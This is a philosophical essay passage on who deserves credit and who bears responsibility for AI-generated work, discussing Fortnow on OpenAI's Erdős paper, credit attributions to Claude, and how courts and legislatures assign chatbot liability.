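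Authorship combines credit with responsibility, but the two can belong to different parties. If Lean has checked a proof, the human responsible for it has little left to vouch for except the formal definitions. Checking them doesn't amount to discovering the proof, any more than refereeing every line of a paper does. It is therefore sensible to require that a human take responsibility, but this requirement doesn't determine who deserves credit for the idea.

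In *Authorship in the AI Age*, Lance Fortnow discusses OpenAI's May 2026 paper on Paul Erdős's problem of how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the whole company had achieved the result, so it would be wrong to single out the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Fortnow agreed in this case, and compared the paper with the one on the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line and nearly three thousand names at the end.

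Fortnow thinks that a model becomes a tool once a company releases it, so an outsider who uses it to solve a problem needn't name the company as an author. On this view, who counts as the author of a proof would depend on whether the public had access to the model, even if the same model produced the same proof. That may be a convenient rule for journals, but it doesn't establish who or what did the mathematics.

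In another of Fortnow's examples, you write a paper with a student by email, then learn that the student was mostly passing your messages to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow would take the student's name off, but finds it strange to publish the paper as yours alone. That strangeness suggests the replies were a contribution, even though the publishers' rules leave nobody to credit for them.

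Other mathematicians see no puzzle. The blog Silicon Reckoner compares the model to a train, remarking that nobody expects a passenger to pay the fare to the train. But the model supplied the argument, while a train contributes nothing to what its passengers say. Some people already talk as if the model were a colleague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to "Claude and Levent Alpoge", as one might name two human co-authors.

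### What an institution can settle

If standing in a practice depends on how others treat you, as Fenoglio thinks, these decisions don't just provide evidence that a chatbot isn't answerable for its words. They help make that true, much as the organisers of the match with Kasparov made Deep Blue a player. But each decision settles standing only within one institution. A ten-year-old can tell a neighbour that the shop is shut, even if no court would hold her liable for being wrong. So a court that holds the owner responsible instead of the chatbot hasn't shown that the chatbot told its user nothing.

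Institutions also have their own reasons for assigning responsibility. The Munich court pointed out that the publishers could hardly sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google's duties were as limited as it argued, the publishers might have had no effective remedy. That is a good reason to hold Google liable, but it would apply equally if a random process had assembled the sentences.

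The law lets companies own property and be sued without settling whether companies have beliefs. A legislature could do the same for chatbots and require developers to set aside money for damages against each one. A customer in Moffatt's position could then sue the chatbot itself, but the sentence about the 90 days would still mean what it meant in 2022.
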